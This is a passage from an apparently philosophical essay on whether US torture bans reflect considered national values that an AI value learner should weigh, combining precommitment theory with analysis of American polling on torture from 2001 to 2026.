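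His worked example is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and its members vote independently. If each member is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore appears to favour a popular vote only on questions where each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 will almost certainly be wrong.

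Kis argues that a voter's accuracy falls as the electorate grows. Studying an issue takes time, and it improves the outcome only if it changes the voter's vote from wrong to right and that vote decides the result. If studying raises his chance of being right from 60 to 80 per cent, and his vote has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, then studying raises the chance of a correct outcome by one in five million. It is therefore rational for him to stay fairly ignorant. Scattered errors might cancel out, but shared ignorance pushes many voters in the same direction, especially when they are judging the interests of people whose lives are very unlike their own.

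Representatives do better because studying public questions is their job and each of their votes counts for more. But a representative who knows his voters are mistaken may still give way to them to keep his seat, possibly from decent motives if he believes his opponents would do worse. Kis thinks this is tolerable for most policies but not where someone's rights are at stake. Judges do not need voters' support to keep their posts, an individual can bring them a complaint however unpopular he is, and both sides have to answer each other's arguments. Kis relies on control after the event rather than exact instructions. Voters can remove their representatives, and a legislature can rewrite a law that the court has struck down or, with enough support, amend the constitution.

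Applied to torture, the argument rests on how each decision was made and no longer depends on anyone having been mad with fear. Diplomats spent years negotiating the Convention, and critics got some of the American conditions changed before the Senate voted. In 2002 a small group approved the CIA's techniques in secret, relying on claims that the Senate Intelligence Committee later found to be wrong. The first procedure was more likely to catch a mistake, whether or not torture is ever justified. This gives a value learner a better reason to rank the ban above the programme than a guess about the officials' state of mind would.

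This reason is also limited. If Congress had held hearings and then openly repealed the torture statute, the procedure would have been about as good as the one that produced it, and Kis's argument would not favor the older decision. His argument also rests on self-government, which requires a community to treat all its citizens as equals, but most of the CIA's prisoners were not American citizens. His point about distant people applies very strongly to them, because American voters knew almost nothing about them and had little reason to find out. But the safeguard he recommends, a court that hears any individual's complaint, was mostly closed to them.

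### Binding other people

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster called his earlier remark about elections a mistake and wrote, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He thought it misleading to treat a society as a single person on a larger scale. Constitutions may bind other people instead of the people who write them, and they may not be able to bind anyone. Rothwell explains the second worry by pointing out that ropes held Ulysses to the mast, but a constitution cannot physically stop an official who decides to ignore it.

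Three years later, Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, examined the traditional claim that precommitment is a "cold" decision made to forestall "hot" ones, and distinguished strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his army has a strategic purpose. He may have no fear of panicking and simply want the enemy to see that he cannot retreat. Governments can also have strategic reasons for signing treaties. A government that bans torture so that other countries will not torture its captured soldiers has made a real commitment, but the ban may reveal more about what it wants from other countries than about any distrust of itself.

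Rothwell agrees that Elster made a mistake, but thinks it was a different one from the one he admitted. She thinks he, his supporters and his critics all assumed that a genuine commitment has to be self-imposed. Supporters of constitutions therefore look for indirect ways in which the people chose them, and opponents show that the people did not. In her view, whether the people chose a constitution is irrelevant, because people have many commitments they never chose. Some come from facts about the natural world and others from social practices. People then decide whether to fulfil, break or undo these commitments.

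This gives her an answer to both of Elster's worries. A constitution can commit people who had no part in writing it, so it does not matter that the framers bound others. It also constrains people by changing what their actions mean. If an official violates it, his fellow citizens and often other governments regard the violation as serious, even if nobody stops him.

The distinction between breaking a commitment and undoing it fits the American case very well. The United States broke its commitment without withdrawing from the Convention or repealing the statute, and the CIA's worry about losing political backing in 2003 shows that officials knew they were breaking it. But Rothwell's solution makes it harder to learn values from law, because if a country can be committed to something its people never chose, the commitment by itself is weak evidence that they care about it. She does not want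 to cut the link between values and commitments completely, and she allows that choice may still matter to whether a government is a good one. Her account can explain why the United States was still bound in 2002, but finding out whether Americans valued the ban takes evidence about who adopted it and why.

### The three texts against the five conditions

| Condition | Eighth Amendment | Convention | Torture statute |
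|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | No, except in the sense that the country is the same | Largely: the same state, and some of the same politicians | In part: Congress restricts officials and leaves itself free |
| Foreseen temptation | By some supporters of a bill of rights | Yes, in Article 2(2) | Little sign of it |
| Lucid adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact instruction | No | Yes on emergencies, no on what counts as severe | More exact, but open to dispute on intent and severity |
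| Independent restrainer | Courts, but only for punishment | No body with power to stop an interrogation | No: the Justice Department enforces it |

The Eighth Amendment does worst on the first condition. Everyone who voted for it had been dead for well over a century by 2001, and the electorate of 1791 excluded women and enslaved people. The Convention comes much closer, since Jesse Helms, who had bargained over the conditions attached to it in 1990, was still in the Senate at the time of the attacks. The torture statute has a different problem. Congress restricted the officials who might carry out torture but kept its own power to repeal the law by an ordinary vote, so it did not precommit itself to anything.

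A torture ban also differs from Ulysses' ropes because it mainly protects the prisoner, while the ropes protected Ulysses himself. Allen notes that most ancient Greek city-states did not permit the torture of citizens but had no such rule for slaves and foreigners. That ban was closer to self-protection than the Convention is, but few people today would think this made it a better rule. If a prisoner has a claim not to be tortured, it does not depend on whether his captors are the same agent that promised not to torture. The Ulysses model leaves out this claim because only Ulysses and his crew have anything at stake in the story.

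The Convention shows the most foresight. Patrick Henry's 1788 warning was very accurate, but the clause his side obtained barely applies to interrogation. Congress wrote the torture statute largely to carry out a treaty obligation, and the statute does not mention emergencies.

Congress and the Senate adopted all three texts in reasonably calm conditions, although the Eighth Amendment's wording goes back to an English Parliament that had just removed a king. But calm may not have been enough. In Homer, Circe told Ulysses in detail what the Sirens would do and how to get past them. The senators of 1990 had neither such a warning nor comparable experience of the fear that would follow a large attack on American cities, so even with clear heads they may have underestimated what they were giving up. Congress responded to such an attack in October 2001 by adding a conspiracy offence to the torture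 statute, so its behaviour does not fit a simple contrast between calm and panic.

None of the three texts gives exact instructions, and none mentions waterboarding or sleep deprivation. An order not to cause "severe" pain is less clear than an order not to release Ulysses. Levinson observes that an absolute ban makes explicit definitions even more important, because people agree far more easily that torture is wrong than on what the word covers. The limit that Congress enacted in 2015 is much closer to an exact instruction, since it restricts interrogators to the techniques in a published manual.

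Of the model's conditions, the one requiring an independent restrainer fails most plainly for the CIA's prisoners. Spinoza's king gave his instructions to judges, but none of the three texts gave anyone outside the executive branch the power to stop an interrogation. A summary from Oxford University Press says that in 2002 political appointees in the Justice Department read the treaty and the statute relatively narrowly, and argued that Congress had only limited power to direct a president's conduct of a war. Career lawyers there and at the Pentagon were unpersuaded and dismayed, but they lacked the power to enforce the ban.

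Vague instructions and a weak restrainer make a commitment likelier to break, but they cast doubt on a person's sincerity only if he asked for them. Ulysses could have wanted very much to be tied even if his crew tied him badly. The United States did ask for weaker enforcement of the Convention, by opting out of the International Court's jurisdiction and by declaring that its own courts could not apply the treaty directly. That could mean that it was half-hearted about banning torture, or that it was wary of treaties in general. The Senate's insistence on a similar constitutional reservation to the Genocide Convention makes the second explanation more plausible, since hardly anyone would conclude from that reservation that senators were half-hearted about preventing genocide.

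## Why a considered commitment might outrank a present desire

If the United States fully meant its bans on torture, they might predict what Americans value. They might also have authority, meaning that they should prevail even when Americans want something else. The smoker who gave his sister a cheque shows the difference. The cheque is evidence that he wants to stop, and she can test that evidence by asking him again in a month. But if he begs her today to tear up the cheque, she already knows that he wants both to stop and to smoke. She has to decide which wish counts for more, and further evidence about his wishes may not tell her.

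Most philosophers who defend the authority of commitments base it on how a person or a people came to hold them. Others think a ban on torture gets its authority from what torture is, so it hardly matters who adopted the ban or how.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. These are first-order desires, because they are about what to do. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he does something he wants to do, but he can still meaningfully claim that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton,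 has the same cravings and may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt's account ranks a higher desire above a lower one held at the same time, but gives no priority to an earlier desire over a later one. His unwilling addict hates his craving while he has it. If fear was the craving in the United States after 2001, and the bans expressed the wish to be free of it, Frankfurt's account supports the ban in 2002 only if Americans in 2002 still wanted it to restrain them. Frankfurt also imagines an addict who is delighted with his addiction, would restore it if it faded, and takes the drug of his own free will. A country that came to approve of its own readiness to torture would be in this second addict's position, whatever its Senate had ratified years before.

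A second-order volition is not necessarily a considered one, either. Frankfurt admits in a footnote that a person may form one capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a desire about desires is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't explain why it should prevail. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and appealing to a third order raises the same question. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question to ask, but Watson called this arbitrary.

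*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes Frankfurt's two attempts to improve the answer. He first compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop when he has no doubts left and expects another check to give the same result. Later he argued that it is enough to be satisfied with a desire, meaning that one has no inclination to change one's state of mind. Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a test, and for a country it clearly is. Most Americans before 2001 would have counted as satisfied with the ban simply because they had little reason to think about torture. Checking a sum is a better comparison because it involves some work. The Convention's drafters did some of this work when they considered emergencies and decided against an exception.

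### Wanting and valuing

Watson's theory separates valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. These values have a better claim to represent him than a desire like the squash player's because they express his judgement of what is worth doing.

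Watson thinks that people usually commit themselves to courses of action, and only afterwards form wishes about their own desires. His view suits a torture ban better than Frankfurt's theory does, because the ban regulates acts rather than desires.

Watson also describes something close to what may have happened after the attacks. A strong desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement, so that he thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and in a cool moment he regrets having been influenced. One can therefore compare his judgements from before and after the desire. In the American case, the government's 1999 report and the Senate's 2015 vote both opposed torture. But two Republican presidential nominees in a row favoured bringing back harsh techniques, so the later judgement was far from unanimous. The officials of 2002 also differ from the squash player, because they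 concluded, after taking legal advice, that the techniques were worth using. Unless fear had distorted that conclusion, Watson's theory would treat it as an expression of what they valued.

A solemn rule does not always express a value. Watson mentions a man who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it out of habit, although he sees no justification for staying married. A country could likewise hold to a ban out of habit, having learned to recite it without ever examining it. Watson adds that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, this would be evidence that he did not hold it. A value learner that follows Watson's theory therefore cannot ignore conduct altogether.

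### Ranking the rankings

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a single ordering of preferences cannot by itself describe a person's welfare, his choices and his view of what ought to happen, although economists often use one for all three. He used torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If hearing about it does not make you worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment.

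The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's ethical preferences from his subjective ones. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen welcomed the distinction but pointed out that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their preference orderings. Suppose an official can question a prisoner humanely, threaten him or torture him. The official ranks torture first when guided by fear, threats first when guided by concern for his career, and humane questioning first when guided by his moral view. He might prefer to be someone who acts on the moral ordering, and failing that on the career ordering, with the fearful one last. He may still act out of fear on a bad day, and a record of his choices alone would not show his other orderings or how he ranks them.

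Sen's method describes a conflict like the American one well, and some proposals for AI systems that act on what people would want after reflection rely on a similar idea. But Watson's objection also applies to Sen's method, because a ranking of rankings is itself a ranking. A value learner could record that Americans would rather act on the ban than on their fear without showing that the ban should take priority.

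### From a person to a people

González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, applies Frankfurt's idea to politics. If a person is freer when higher-order desires constrain his lower ones, a people that democratically adopts a constitutional right may be governing itself more fully than one that follows each passing majority. The analogy assumes that a people can have something like second-order volitions, but Lampert (2021) argues that a formal group agent must be a wanton, an agent without them. If he is right, the authority of a national commitment must come from something other than the structure of a national will.

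The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, as González-Ricoy summarises him, divides American lawmaking into two tracks. On the constitutional track, citizens become deeply involved, argue at length and reach wide agreement on fundamental questions. On the ordinary track, most citizens give politics little attention and their representatives bargain with one another. Ackerman holds that constitutional decisions outrank ordinary ones because far more citizens took a serious part in making them. His main examples are the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War and the New Deal of the 1930s. He later added the civil rights laws of the 1960s, so a statute can also qualify if enough public argument lies behind it.

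On Ackerman's terms, the Convention and the torture statute almost certainly do not qualify, because both came from ordinary politics. Only the Senate voted on the treaty, and Congress passed the statute as one section of a long bill authorising State Department spending. Amnesty International had campaigned against torture since the early 1970s, but the issue decided no American election, and no movement comparable to the civil rights movement demanded either measure. A later Congress that repealed the statute would therefore have as much authority as the one that passed it. The Eighth Amendment does qualify, as part of the founding, but it barely covers interrogation. The CIA's secret programme ranks lower than the treaty and the statute because the public had no part in it on either track.

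A defender of the ban could reply that people do not mobilise for a rule that nobody opposes. In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, David Luban argues that torture used to be incompatible with American values, and points out that Americans had condemned governments that torture and given refuge to people who feared it. The public may have ignored the Senate's vote because it took the answer for granted, but an indifferent public would have behaved in much the same way. Ackerman demands prolonged public argument, and such argument shows whether people still hold a principle after hearing the best case against it, but before 2001 few Americans had heard a serious case for torture.

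Jed Rubenfeld, another constitutional scholar, attaches more importance to what a people does after adopting a commitment. In *Freedom and Time* (2001), he argues that a nation governs itself over time by making commitments and living up to them, not only by doing what its citizens currently want. A person who followed each day's preferences could not have a marriage or a career, because both require keeping commitments on days when he would rather not. Rubenfeld need not assume that later generations are mad or weak-willed, so his theory avoids Waldron's main objection to the comparison with Ulysses.

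Rubenfeld's theory is more favorable to the torture bans because it allows a commitment that began with little public debate to become a real part of national life. The philosopher Scanlon suggests something similar about individuals: a desire can truly belong to someone because of its role in his life and its relation to his other desires, even if he did not freely adopt it. By that standard, the ban is supported by the refuge Americans gave to people fleeing torture and by Congress's decisions to tighten the rules in 2004, 2005 and 2015. But the United States had been a party to the Convention for less than seven years at the time of the attacks, and the CIA, according to its inspector general, already had a history of trouble over interrogation. It is hard to tell how much of this record shows the country keeping a commitment rather than just announcing one.

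Long practice can also entrench terrible commitments. For more than seventy years, the U.S. Constitution required the return of people who escaped from slavery. Few people today would argue that this long observance gave Americans a better reason to keep returning them.

### Authority from what the ban forbids

In *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (2005), Kim Lane Scheppele separates the moral case for an absolute ban from the legal one. She believes torture is always wrong because of the dignity owed even to terrorists, and she calls the legal argument "rougher terrain". The moral argument does not depend on ratification, so if it is sound, the ban would have authority over Americans even if they had never adopted it.

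Henry Shue's essay *Torture* (1978) explains what might make torture distinctively wrong. Most people accept that soldiers may sometimes kill their enemies but not that they may torture them, although death is usually the greater harm. Shue argues that the two differ because an enemy in combat can fight back, whereas a torturer attacks someone who is already defenceless. To the objection that a prisoner can end his suffering by talking, Shue replies that this helps only a prisoner who has the information, and only if his captors can tell when he has given them all of it. Even then, the prisoner must betray a cause that he may value more than his life.

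In 1978 Shue conceded that torture might be justified in an imagined emergency, but he wanted it to remain illegal so that anyone who tortured would have to justify himself in court. Nearly thirty years later he withdrew the concession, arguing that the imagined case leaves out everything that makes real torture uncertain and likely to spread. An argument from content may therefore allow exceptions at first, because its strength depends on what one thinks torture involves. But it applies as fully to a foreign prisoner in a secret jail as to a citizen, whereas theories of self-government hardly cover the prisoner.

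In *Torture and Positive Law*, Waldron (2004) argues that the ban on torture is a "legal archetype", which *Pain and Powerlessness* explains as a rule that makes vivid the purpose of a whole area of law and so matters beyond what it directly forbids. He sees it as a symbol of a commitment to break the link between law and brutality. In a 1952 case about stomach pumping, the Supreme Court called police methods "too close to the rack and the screw". The comparison worked because everyone took for granted that the rack was forbidden. If judges could authorise torture, they would find it harder to condemn lesser cruelty by comparing it to torture.

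Waldron's argument depends partly on a prediction about how legal systems behave, and evidence could count against that prediction. *Reflections on Waldron's Archetypes* (2011) raises a different problem, arguing that the archetype can make a real difference to the legal order only if "brutality" has a wide meaning, but Waldron gives the word a narrow one. A wide meaning would be awkward for him in the United States, where the law allows executions and prolonged solitary confinement, because someone could reasonably doubt that such a legal system has broken with brutality. The archetype argument is therefore less secure than Shue's, which would apply even in a legal system that was brutal in every other way.

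### A calm decision to permit torture

The two kinds of theory give opposite answers in an imaginary case. Suppose a peaceful country elects a constitutional convention, debates for two years with every newspaper covering the arguments, and then adopts by a large majority a constitution that lets judges order torture. This constitution would meet Ackerman's standard better than the Convention against Torture did in the United States. After a few decades of steady observance, it would also have a claim to authority on Rubenfeld's terms. Watson would have to accept that the people who voted for it in a cool moment had expressed their values.

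On the content view, the permission would carry no weight. A prisoner tortured in that country would be as defenceless as one anywhere else, however good the debate had been. Seth Kreimer takes this position on proposals for supervised torture in *“Torture Lite,” “Full Bodied” Torture, and the Insulation of Legal Conscience*, arguing that torture is deeply inconsistent with the legal system as it should be, whatever procedures accompany it. González-Ricoy reports a similar point from Waldron, that if a people voted for dictatorship, there might be a democratic reason to let them have it, but that would not make dictatorship democratic.

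The imaginary constitution would still be excellent evidence of what its people valued. A value learner that relied on it to predict their views would be right, but on the content view it should not help them torture.

A learner that deferred to considered commitments simply because they were considered would have to respect both the American ban and the imaginary permission. A learner that respected only the ban would need some other way of knowing that torture is wrong, and the Americans' commitment would then add much less. Germany's 1949 constitution combines the two approaches by leaving most questions to the people and their representatives but making the protection of human dignity unamendable. Ackerman himself has written that he would prefer this arrangement to the American one. But somebody still has to decide what should be unamendable, and people who disagree about torture are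 likely to disagree about that too.

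## Opinion about torture under threat and in calm

Average American support for torture was lower in the first years after September 2001 than later, and no poll found a majority in favour until 2009. This pattern doesn't fit the comparison between what Americans said after the attacks and Ulysses' begging, which assumes that fear changed their minds about torture. If it had, support should have peaked just after the attacks and fallen as the fear wore off.

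### The polls from 2001 to 2009

The fullest collection of polls is *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues (2010). It covers 32 polls, with about 30,000 respondents in total, on torturing suspected terrorists to get information or save lives. On average, 55 per cent opposed torture and 40.8 per cent favoured it. In the earliest poll, from October 2001, 45 per cent would let the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks, and 53 per cent would not. Gallup's *A Retrospective Look at How Americans View Torture* describes the public then as "still reeling". A majority first favoured torture in June 2009, by 52 per cent to 47, several months after Obama ended the CIA programme.

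None of the 26 polls taken before 2009 found a majority in favour of torture, but in five of them opposition was 50 per cent or less. Gronke and colleagues' conclusion that a majority opposed torture throughout Bush's presidency is therefore slightly too strong.

Average support for torture across polls was about 37 per cent in both 2001–2003 and 2004–2006, 46 per cent in 2007–2008 and 48 per cent in 2009. Pollsters asked different questions in different years, so part of this rise could come from the wording, but two series that kept the same wording suggest that most of it was real. The Associated Press asked whether torturing suspected terrorists for information can often, sometimes, rarely or never be justified, and the share answering "often" or "sometimes" rose from 38 per cent in December 2005 to 52 per cent in June 2009. The Pew Research Center asked almost the same question, and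 the share rose from 43 per cent in July 2004 to 54 per cent in November 2009, with some fluctuation in between.

One comparison does favour the fear explanation. Gallup repeated its October 2001 question in January 2005, and support had fallen from 45 to 39 per cent. *Terrorism fears in US have eased since 9/11* (FOX 5 New York, 2026) reports Gallup figures showing that worry about terrorism peaked in October 2001, when 59 per cent of Americans feared that they or a relative would become a victim. Fear may therefore have raised support by a few points in 2001. But the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared between the two polls and could explain the fall equally well.

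The collection also has no poll from before the attacks, so it cannot show how much they changed opinion. The best substitute is a survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which asked in 1999 and 2016 about torturing captured enemy fighters for military information. Rappler reports that the share calling this wrong fell from 66 to 48 per cent across all the countries surveyed. The World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016) says that American attitudes hardened over the same period. These changes are consistent with a lasting effect of the attacks, but the surveys were 17 years apart, and many other things could also explain the changes.

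Soldiers are a useful check because they were in far more danger than the civilians polled by telephone. In a 2006 survey of Americans serving in Iraq, 39 per cent of marines and 36 per cent of army soldiers thought torture justified to gather information. Support rose to 44 and 41 per cent when the question was about saving a comrade's life. These figures are close to those for civilians that year, so living with danger did not make soldiers noticeably more supportive of torture. But soldiers also differ from civilians in that they are trained in the laws of war and would have to do the torturing. Gronke and colleagues cite studies that found later trauma, alcoholism and suicide among Greek, French and Brazilian torturers.

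### What the wording does to the figures

Pollsters got very different answers within months of each other, depending on what they asked.

| Date | Pollster | Question | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Gallup | Torture known terrorists who know details of future attacks | 45% | 53% |
| November 2001 | Christian Science Monitor/TIPP | Could you envision a scenario in which you would support torturing suspects? | 32% | 66% |
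| March 2003 | Fox News | Use any means necessary, including physical torture, to protect the country from attacks | 42% | 44% |
| September 2003 | ABC News | Physically torture suspects in an attempt to get information | 23% | 73% |
| January 2005 | Gallup | Same as October 2001 | 39% | 59% |
| November 2005 | Gallup | Torture suspected terrorists who may know details | 38% | 56% |
| August 2006 | Time | Allow torture of suspects as a way to prevent attacks | 15% | 81% |
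| June 2009 | Associated Press | Torture of suspects often or sometimes justified | 52% | 47% |
| 2009 | Gallup | "Harsh interrogation techniques" justified | 55% | 36% |

In their 2003 polls, Fox News told respondents that the information would protect the country, whereas ABC News mentioned only an attempt to get information. This difference probably explains much of the 19-point gap in support. Gallup's switch from known to suspected terrorists in 2005 made almost no difference. The Time result is an outlier with no obvious cause, but leaving it out barely changes the averages, which become 54.2 per cent opposed and 41.7 per cent in favour. Gallup's 55 per cent in 2009 is hard to interpret because the question neither used the word "torture" nor named a technique, so respondents could imagine whatever techniques they found tolerable.

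Another problem is how to count people who answer "rarely". Gronke and colleagues, following Pew's practice, count them as opponents, which puts the Associated Press poll of December 2005 at 38 per cent in favour and 59 per cent opposed. The agency's own report, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Most in U.S. Say Torture Can Be Just* (2005), counted them as supporters and reported 61 per cent in favour. Both counts are correct, since someone who thinks torture is rarely justified is closer to an opponent than to an enthusiast, but still rejects the Convention's rule that no circumstances justify it. The polls show much less support for the ban if only people who answer "never" are counted as accepting that rule. In Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009), only 25 per cent of respondents said that torture was never justified.

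Yet many people who accept exceptions also support a ban that has none. About six weeks after the Pew poll, pollsters at the University of Maryland asked about an international convention under which governments should never use physical torture. They report in *Majority of Americans Approve Complete Ban on Torture* (2009) that 59 per cent favoured it and 39 per cent thought it too restrictive, but only 21 per cent wanted to change international conventions to allow physical torture. A person can accept exceptions and support the ban without being confused, since Henry Shue held much the same position in 1978. A value learner that asked only whether torture is ever justified would miss this support for the ban.

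Opposition was strongest when pollsters named the technique. In two polls from 2004, around 80 per cent opposed holding a prisoner's head under water, about as many opposed electric shocks, and at least 84 per cent opposed sexual humiliation. Three-quarters opposed stripping prisoners. About two-thirds accepted sleep deprivation, and small majorities accepted loud noise and stress positions. One poll described a prisoner who very probably had information critical to stopping an attack, while the other mentioned only the campaign against terrorism, but support was not consistently higher in the first. In 2007, when CNN described waterboarding as producing "the sensation of drowning", opposition was lower, at 58 per cent.

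### Party loyalty as an explanation

If people had panicked in 2001 and later calmed down, they should have become less willing to torture over the decade. The actual rise came late and mainly among Republicans. The Maryland pollsters had asked about the convention in 2004 as well, when Republicans were slightly more likely than the public as a whole to favour a complete ban. Republican support for the ban then fell from 68 to 44 per cent by 2009, which accounts for nearly all of the change in the national figure, from 66 to 59. (Gronke and colleagues mistakenly give the national figures as the Republican ones.)

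Over the same years, Republicans became less willing to approve several of the techniques. Their support for sleep deprivation fell from 77 to 65 per cent and for loud noise from 66 to 57, although their opposition to holding a prisoner's head under water also weakened, from 79 to 68 per cent. If fear had made them more hostile to the ban, it would probably also have made them more willing to approve the acts. The pattern makes more sense if "torture" had become a partisan issue. Steven Kull, who directed the polling, suggested that Republicans feared prosecutors would use the rules against Bush's officials. Gronke and colleagues compare support for torture to support for the death penalty, which politicians use to show they are tough on crime. They also note that the first majority appeared as the former vice-president Dick Cheney returned to public life to defend the programme.

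This explanation has limits. In Pew's April 2009 poll, 64 per cent of Republicans said torture was often or sometimes justified, but so did 36 per cent of Democrats. Support among independents rose from 44 to 54 per cent in two months, although Pew interviewed only 260 of them in April, so the size of the rise is uncertain. An opinion that follows a party's can also be sincere, since someone who trusts Cheney on defence may conclude from his speeches that the methods were necessary. The timing makes it harder to dismiss such opinions as panic, but it does not show how much thought people gave them.

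Supporters also overestimated how many people agreed with them. Just before the 2008 election, Gronke and colleagues asked 1,000 people for their own view of torture and what they thought the average American's view was. The 15 per cent who thought torture often justified believed that more than a third of the public agreed with them. The 30 per cent who thought it sometimes justified believed that 62 per cent of the public shared their view and that another 8 per cent thought it often justified. The 29 per cent who rejected torture altogether guessed most accurately. Psychologists call this mistake false consensus. Gronke and colleagues suspect that Cheney and other politicians made it too, but they had no survey of officials to test this. Many journalists wrote that most Americans backed torture if it would stop an attack, so a value learner that inferred public opinion from news reports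 of the time would probably have got it wrong.

### From 2011 to 2026

The 2009 majority persisted. In August 2011, Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent thought torture was often or sometimes justified, while 42 per cent thought it rarely or never was. After the Senate Intelligence Committee published its study in December 2014, several pollsters asked about the CIA's methods. *Americans Have Taken Ownership of the CIA's Interrogation Program*, a Brookings commentary, collects the results. In an NBC and Wall Street Journal poll, 51 per cent called the interrogations acceptable "under the circumstances" and 28 per cent called them wrong. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll, 59 per cent supported them and 31 per cent were opposed.

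The commentary argues that support for the programme was not left over from a panic. The best evidence for this is another question from the ABC and Post poll, about torturing suspects in future. It used the word "torture" and was not about excusing something already done in a crisis. Even so, 17 per cent said torture could often be justified and 40 per cent sometimes, while 20 per cent said never. By then Americans had had 13 years to calm down and had just read the most detailed account of the methods ever published, or headlines about it. Support was again lower when the pollster named a technique. TIME reports a CBS poll from the same month in which 49 per cent said tactics such as waterboarding were sometimes justified and 36 per cent said never.

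A poll from March 2016 fits the fear explanation better. Reuters and Ipsos found that 63 per cent thought torture could often or sometimes be justified, up from the roughly 50 per cent Reuters had reported in earlier years. TIME reports that two-thirds of respondents thought an attack in the United States was likely within six months. The poll opened on 22 March, the day of the Brussels bombings, and within five months of attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. Eighty-two per cent of Republicans agreed that torture could be justified, but so did 53 per cent of Democrats, whose support party loyalty does not easily explain. However, Trump was then campaigning on a promise to bring waterboarding back. The question, as The Washington Times (2016) quotes it, also concerned torture "against terrorists", and omitting "suspected" may have raised the figure. In a Red Cross survey published that December,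 46 per cent of Americans accepted torture of captured enemy fighters. According to TIME, 30 per cent called it wrong, and about a quarter took neither side.

Pollsters seem to have largely stopped asking about torture since then. For the 25th anniversary of the attacks, Change Research's *Voter Views on September 11, 25 Years Later* (2026) covered the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, airport screening and conspiracy theories, but not interrogation. In other anniversary polling, Gallup found in August 2026 that 37 per cent of Americans worried about themselves or a relative becoming a victim of terrorism. A Reuters and Ipsos poll reported in The Standard's *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026) found that 65 per cent opposed one form of electronic surveillance of citizens. The closest recent question about treating captured or helpless enemies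 comes from December 2025, after American military strikes on boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. YouGov (2025) reports that Americans were more than twice as likely to call killing the survivors unjustified as justified. None of these figures can replace a question about torture, and a value learner should not assume that the majorities of 2011 to 2016 still hold.

### Experiments on threat

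Randomly assigning people to different versions of a question can separate the effect of fear from everything else that changes between polls taken years apart. In 2004 the Maryland pollsters varied how likely a prisoner was to have information and how important that information was. Hassner (2022) reports in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* that more people supported coercion when the chance that the prisoner had information was strong rather than modest, and when the information concerned an attack rather than a member of a terrorist group. He also cites Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit (2018), who argue that mentioning terrorism, especially the September 11 attacks, raises support for torture, while describing the methods lowers it.

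Such experiments show that people respond to threats they read about, but not that fear has distorted their judgement. Someone who thinks the benefits of torture could outweigh its wrongness has a reason to answer differently when a hundred lives are at stake, even when calm. To isolate the effect of fear, an experimenter would have to frighten some people without changing the facts of the case.

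Lerner, Gonzalez, Small and Fischhoff came closer in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Within a few months of the attacks, they prompted nearly a thousand Americans to feel either fear or anger about them. Frightened people saw more risk and leaned towards conciliatory policies, such as closer ties with Muslim countries. Angry people saw less risk and were more inclined to deport foreigners without valid visas. The experiment did not ask about torture, but it suggests that the Ulysses comparison may rest on the wrong emotion. Hassner reports that respondents in a survey experiment by Carlsmith and Sood (2009) were more willing to torture a prisoner they thought guilty of terrorism, regardless of what they read about whether torture would work. That looks more like a wish to punish than a frightened attempt to prevent the next attack.

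Hassner's own experiments, from April 2021, show that support can be high without a recent attack. He asked 1,031 Americans, recruited online, to imagine that the CIA held a suspect who knew something about a coming attack and was more likely to cooperate if interrogators kept him awake. In the basic version, 76 per cent approved, including 67 per cent of Democrats. Another group also read that the man would probably reveal nothing new and could only help confirm existing suspicions, and 74 per cent approved. A third group read that the interrogation might last a month, and approval fell to 60 per cent overall and from 84 to 47 per cent among independents.

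In a second survey of 1,116 people, Hassner told respondents how long the torture would take, and support fell by 30 per cent. They objected because a long interrogation seemed cruel, not because they expected it to fail. Earlier pollsters had asked about "not allowing the detainee to sleep" without saying for how long, and most people said yes. The CIA kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, so those polls are weak evidence that the public would have approved of what the agency did.

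### The dispute over panic

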